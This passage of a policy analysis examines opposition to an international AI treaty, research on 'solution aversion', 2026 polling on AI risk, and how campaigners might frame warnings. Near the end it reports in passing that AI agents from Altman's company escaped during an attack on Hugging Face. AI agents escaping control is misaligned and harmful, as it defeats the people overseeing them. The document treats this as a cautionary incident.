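Trump's version of the argument contradicts the charge that AI companies support regulation to entrench themselves. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that would ruin the companies are a poor way to entrench them. The charge also fits some supporters of regulation much better than others. Bengio and Hinton do not run frontier companies, and the Future of Life Institute wants criminal liability for AI executives,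 which is unlikely to benefit incumbents. Although a company's self-interest is a poor reason to dismiss the risk, it does justify examining the details of the company's proposal, especially whom it exempts and whether it would restrict open weights.

### Countries without frontier AI

Many poorer countries fear that an AI treaty would copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty recognises five states as nuclear-armed because they had tested a weapon before 1967, and it bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. In return, the other members were promised peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks. India never signed, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

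A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI, while seven countries had joined all of them. The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would add to this imbalance by giving vetoes only to the United States and China. A ban on open-weight models would also hurt people who cannot afford to pay an American company for access.

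A complete ban on superintelligence would be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one important way, because nobody could have what the others had given up. A licensing system that let a few American companies continue would be much more like the nuclear treaty in this respect. Poorer countries have few chips now, and without a treaty they would still share the danger if someone else lost control of an AI system. Lula's speech, and Kenya's and South Africa's support for the September call, suggest that many of them object more to being excluded from making the rules than to having rules. Seats on the governing council and guaranteed access to safe models would answer much of that objection, though Washington and Beijing would have to give up some control.

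### Which objections depend on the international remedy

One way to sort the opposition is to imagine that campaigners dropped the treaty and asked only for national laws:

| Objection | If the rules were only national | Effect of making them international |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takeover is a hoax | Remains | None |
| Donors or partisans manufactured the alarm | Remains | Little |
| Developers and the president can manage without a regulator | Remains | Little |
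| Extinction talk distracts from present harms | Remains | Little |
| Incumbents want to shut out rivals | Remains | Stronger if the rules also restrict foreign and open-weight models |
| China would overtake the United States | Strongest here | Weaker if China accepts the same limits and others can check |
| No foreign body should govern Americans | Disappears | Creates the objection |
| Poorer countries would be locked out | Mostly disappears | Creates the objection |

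Most of the administration's opposition would remain if campaigners gave up on international rules. Trump revoked Biden's domestic order, and Sacks opposed a national licensing agency and California's law, before either of them had any AI treaty to oppose. Trump also called the risk a hoax eight days before he attacked the "globalist scheme". Dropping the demand would therefore be unlikely to win over either man, and it would make the objection about China harder to answer.

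Giving up the demand for a treaty might help more with conservatives who already fear AI. Bannon and Beck endorsed a ban that did not mention a treaty, and some of their audience may share Thiel's dread of a world state. The Republican governors who defended state AI laws might also resist a distant regulator. But an international agreement need not create such a regulator. The incident channel and the "joint guardrails" suggest that even Trump distinguishes a deal with Xi from rule by the UN.

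Congress could separate these motives by voting on a bill that limited American developers only after China had accepted the same limits and allowed inspectors to verify compliance, and that left enforcement in the United States to American courts. Politicians who mainly fear losing to China or being governed by foreigners would have little reason to oppose it. Those who still voted against it would probably doubt that inspections could work, not believe the risk is real, or dislike regulation of any kind.

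## Whether the proposed remedy changes belief in the risk

People who dislike regulation may come to doubt the danger it would address. If many people react this way, campaigners who ask for an AI treaty could make their own warning harder to believe.

### Motives and evidence

A treaty on AI could be expensive, oppressive or unenforceable even if superintelligence threatened everyone. Those faults would weaken the last of the six claims that lead from the risk to binding rules, but not the first. Similarly, a patient who dreads surgery may reasonably refuse it, but the dread is not evidence that the tumour is benign.

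People can just as easily overestimate a risk because they favour the remedy. Someone who already wants governments to rein in large technology companies has a motive to believe that AI is dangerous, and someone who wants a bigger defence budget has a motive to exaggerate what China would do with the technology. Since people on either side can have such motives, pointing out an opponent's motive does little to settle the dispute.

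A remedy can still matter indirectly, because it may show what the people giving the warning want. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious existential risk, and that experts are 90 per cent likely to warn about the risk if it is real and 30 per cent likely to warn if it isn't. Hearing a warning should raise the listener's estimate to 25 per cent. But if the listener decides that these experts want global regulation anyway, and would be 80 per cent likely to warn even if the risk weren't real, the estimate should rise only to about 11 per cent. Suspicion can make a warning almost useless as evidence, but it cannot justify an estimate below the original 10 per cent. Even if Sacks were right about regulatory capture, that would not support Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax.

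### Carbon taxes, green technology and guns

Campbell and Kay, two researchers at Duke University, coined the term "solution aversion". *Solution Aversion* (2014) describes four studies, three about the environment and one about crime. In the best-known experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some then evaluated a policy response that emphasised government regulation, such as a carbon tax, while others evaluated one that emphasised the free market, for example through new green technology.

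According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22 per cent of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55 per cent of those who read about a market remedy. Democrats' belief was the same in both groups.

Campbell and Kay also found solution aversion among liberals, in a study about violent home break-ins. People who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed solution was looser gun laws rather than tighter ones.

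The experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. If 60 Republicans took part in the climate experiment, half in each group, the 33-point difference has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 10 to 56 points. Comparing two remedies also cannot show whether regulation lowered Republicans' belief or the market remedy raised it. Some participants may have believed the forecast but denied it to protest the tax.

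Research on related ideas suggests that the true effect is nearer the bottom of that range. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, summarises reviews of climate messages in which the average message changed the mind of about one person in 43. It adds that free-market policies and conservative messengers may work best on conservatives, which matches the direction of Campbell and Kay's result but not its size. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* reports tests of 11 ways of encouraging belief and action on climate change, with more than 51,000 people in 60 countries. The effects on belief did not differ significantly between liberals and conservatives.

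Appeals to conservative values have not proved reliable either. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a 2026 attempt to repeat one such experiment failed. The original experiment changed the values in the message, not the remedy, so the failed replication does not refute solution aversion. But it is a good reason not to base a campaign on one striking result from 2014.

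### The geoengineering experiment

A much larger experiment used *geoengineering*, the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the Earth's environment to offset global warming. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues measured the values of about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England, and compared two types. Hierarchical individualists respect social rank and prize commerce, while egalitarian communitarians associate industry with greed and injustice.

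Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists demanded tighter limits on carbon dioxide than a target the United Nations had approved. In another, they called for investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative to tighter limits. A control group read about a town that made property developers guarantee the cost of new traffic lights. Everyone then read the same scientific article, which the team had compiled from real papers. It warned that climate change would pose risks to the world for well over 1,000 years even if emissions stopped at once.

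The two types disagreed more about the article's validity after reading about emission limits than after reading about geoengineering. This difference was larger in the United States, where reading about emission limits also divided the two types more than reading about traffic lights did.

However, the geoengineering story did not reduce disagreement any more than the control story did. Offering hierarchical individualists a remedy they liked worked about as well as mentioning no remedy. That is encouraging for campaigners who would leave the treaty out of their warnings, but Kahan and colleagues point out that real life has no control group. People hear about climate science while others are arguing about what to do, and the same is true of AI.

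Both groups also contributed to the narrowing. Compared with people who had read about emission limits, hierarchical individualists rated the article's validity 0.17 higher on the team's scale, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower. So slightly more than half of the change came from egalitarian communitarians, who probably found the article more convincing when it supported regulation. This is some of the best evidence that liking a remedy can inflate belief in a risk, although Campbell and Kay found no such effect among Democrats.

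Average confidence in the article hardly changed, which would disappoint a campaigner who hoped to increase belief. The gap between the two types in concern about climate change did not vary significantly either. People who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned than the control group, so the prospect of a technical fix did not make them complacent.

The experiment varied the images along with the remedy. The story about emission limits had pictures of smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the geoengineering story showed futuristic machines, so readers may have reacted to the images as much as to the policies. After the study appeared in a journal as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* objected that the invented story misrepresented what experts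 think about geoengineering. The study's abstract calls geoengineering a "supplement" to emission limits, but the scientists in the story preferred it to stricter limits. A story that represented expert opinion accurately might have had less effect.

A more recent experiment, reported in *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, found that Republicans' policy preferences stayed largely the same regardless of who delivered the message or how it described the technology. Their most common choice was to pursue neither geoengineering nor emission cuts.

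### What AI researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on AI, in which people would read the same warning with a treaty, a national law or no remedy attached. Existing studies vary the warning, the messenger or the policy, but none isolates the effect of proposing a treaty on belief in the risk.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, varied the warning by showing people headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar test on AI experts, who read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings included a passage from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The experiment tested arguments rather than remedies, though the experts who read Aschenbrenner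 might make an interesting comparison group because he argues for an American lead instead of a treaty.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusually interested in the subject. The survey also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell which part of the evening changed attendees' minds.

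The best evidence on international rules comes from a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between pairs of invented policies whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large.

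The exceptions on international rules were China, where respondents preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference. A treaty would therefore do little to attract or repel the average American, although that average could hide a difference between the parties. Across the seven countries, left-right ideology did not affect which kind of rules people wanted. Respondents who were generally willing to give up some sovereignty to solve global problems favored international rules more.

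Belief in the risk may depend more on who delivers the message than on the proposed remedy. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. The first message argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Both groups might reasonably have been wary of executives who could profit from the rules they were proposing. Participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Dial tests use small groups without random assignment, so these results are more useful for suggesting experiments than for drawing conclusions.

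Many people also reject the warning for reasons unrelated to regulation, and removing the treaty from the message would not answer those objections. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 proposed no remedy, yet 26 per cent of Americans in a survey disagreed with it and 59 per cent agreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason, mentioned by about 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems were more important, especially climate change.

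A simple experiment could test directly whether the proposed remedy changes belief in the risk. Researchers would show four groups the same account of the attack on Hugging Face and the same warning from the same scientist. One group would read nothing else. The second would also read that the scientist wanted a federal law, the third that he or she wanted a deal between the United States and China, and the fourth a UN regulator. Everyone would then estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction. To reliably detect a 5-point difference between two groups, the researchers would need nearly 1,600 Republicans in each group, or about 6,300 in all. That is far more than Campbell and Kay had, but less than half the size of Lundgren and Tallberg's survey.

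### The polls of 2026

A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 found that 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reported that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

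The parties agree much more about controlling AI than about working with other countries to do it. Fox News (2026) came closest to asking about a treaty when it asked voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* includes a question about an off switch, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked workers about their jobs.

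| View | Poll | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June, 1,007 likely voters | 86% | 88% | 83% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, October, US adults | 64% | Majority | Majority |
| Somewhat or very worried about losing work to AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March, employed people in a sample of 1,330 | 41% | 50% | 32% |
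| The United States should coordinate with other countries on AI rules | Fox News, May, 1,002 registered voters | 51% | About 60% | About 40% |

The gap between the parties is 5 points on the off switch and about 20 on international coordination. The figures come from different polls, and 86 per cent probably overstates firm support for an off switch, because people tend to agree with almost any reasonable statement when the only alternative is to disagree. Even so, a difference this large suggests that the international part of the remedy divides Americans more than control does. "Coordinate" is a mild word, and a question that mentioned binding obligations or foreign inspectors might well split the parties further.

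Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which covers the same June poll, voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. When the choice was between a ban and mandatory safety standards, 66 per cent chose the standards and 21 per cent the ban. Campaigners for either policy can therefore claim a large majority. The institute campaigns for AI safety, and neither question specified whether other countries would be under the same rules.

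Most voters do not seem to want faster AI development for the sake of competing with China. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News in December that eight in ten favoured careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten wanted to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most voters would choose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than others. Concern also extends beyond Democratic areas. In a survey of almost 6,200 people that concentrated on Republican-leaning states, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that Americans were worried about AI's future.

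It is harder to say whether Trump's attacks in September changed anyone's mind. The Fox News question about other countries predates them by four months, and a single AP-NORC poll cannot show whether Republicans had been more worried in the summer. In a poll published more than three weeks after the "hoax" posts, most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, which suggests that he had not reassured them. But people can object to the pace because of jobs or electricity bills without believing in the extinction risk. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results by party from a June and July survey that repeated core questions from the spring, so a third round would allow a comparison of opinion before and after the attacks.

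### Whether to mention the treaty

Campaigners who want to warn of the risk without calling for a treaty can point to the broad support for the 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction and the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, neither of which mentioned a treaty. Engagious's results suggest going further and arguing for rules without relying on the warning, since voters who do not fear catastrophe may still support useful rules.

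Child safety has been the most successful alternative theme. It helped turn Republicans against a proposed freeze on state AI laws in 2025 that might have prevented California's SB 53, which became law that September. People who cared mostly about chatbots and teenagers thus helped preserve a state's power to regulate the most dangerous AI.

Laws aimed at child safety do little to prevent loss of control over AI. California's SB 243, passed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide and to remind children that they are talking to a machine, but it does not stop a company from training a superintelligence.

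National security has a different drawback as a theme, because it invites the answer that the United States should build the most powerful AI first, which is the race that treaty supporters want to stop. There is also little evidence that it persuades more people. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) tested messages about national security, human rights and the environment. None had an overall effect, and some made Republicans consider climate policy less important. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, testing the most capable models for national security was the least popular form of oversight, at 59 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the most popular.

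Soares, who belongs to the other camp, urged people who fear extinction in a 2025 essay to say so plainly and without embarrassment, because listeners judge a claim partly by how it is delivered. In his view, someone who mumbles about extinction and then changes the subject to biased algorithms makes the fear sound like an odd private belief. Miotti's group, ControlAI, has taken the direct approach in Britain. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. However, that figure counts only those who agreed, and the government still did not introduce the rules.

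Concealment can also backfire. If reporters found that a child-safety campaign was privately seeking a worldwide ban on superintelligence, the discovery would lend some support to Krishnan's charge that the safety lobby gets its laws by stealth, and parents who had joined in good faith might leave.

California's experience also gives some support to the fear that softer demands produce weak law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The milder SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such requirement. A supporter of gradual progress would say that a modest law is better than a vetoed one. A critic would reply that California dropped the shutdown requirement even though 86 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll said they wanted an off switch.

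Much of the dispute goes away if campaigners distinguish between leaving something out and misleading people. A scientist who explains why AI might escape control need not end every talk with a draft treaty, just as a doctor can explain a diagnosis before discussing treatment. But a campaigner who thinks only a treaty would prevent extinction should say so when asked, and should not present a child-safety law as an answer to that danger. Kahan and colleagues recommend showing people with different values remedies that each can accept. With AI, those might include stronger liability, chips that report their location, and a deal with China that American courts would enforce at home. This advice is good only if the remedies would reduce the risk. A popular but ineffective remedy could leave people believing in the danger but wrongly assuming that someone had dealt with it.

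### How far AI resembles climate change

Trump compared AI warnings with climate warnings to dismiss both, but his opponents can also use the comparison to see what might happen to public opinion about AI. Both problems cross borders, and the usual remedies for both restrict business and require international agreement. Americans were once much less divided about the climate. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* cites surveys in which 60 per cent of Democrats and about 50 per cent of Republicans believed in 2001 that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 the figures were 75 and 42 per cent, so the gap had grown from about 10 points to 33.

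Solution aversion could explain part of the fall among Republicans, and enthusiasm for regulation part of the rise among Democrats. Party leadership is at least as plausible a cause. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* finds that politicians in eight countries are more divided than the citizens they represent. AI in the United States may be at a similar stage, where the president calls the danger a hoax while 83 per cent of his party's voters want an off switch. Basu thinks Trump sees the AI boom as his own and the warnings as an attempt to deny him his place in history. If that is right, dropping the treaty would not change how he talks about the risk, and his supporters might follow him whatever remedy campaigners proposed.

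The comparison with climate change fails because AI researchers have reached no similar consensus about extinction. According to the paper on public consensus, 87 per cent of scientists think climate change is mostly man-made. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone is not rejecting a scientific consensus, so campaigners should be slower to attribute that doubt to solution aversion.

Oil companies spent years casting doubt on climate science, whereas the heads of leading AI companies are among those warning about AI. This should make the warnings more credible, since a company does not usually gain by calling its product deadly. Yet the executives' warnings did not convince conservatives in the first round of dial tests. Incidents may persuade them better. When Engagious rewrote its message for the second round, it could draw on the attack on Hugging Face. Listeners could see that agents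 from Altman's company had already escaped, whether or not they trusted his predictions.
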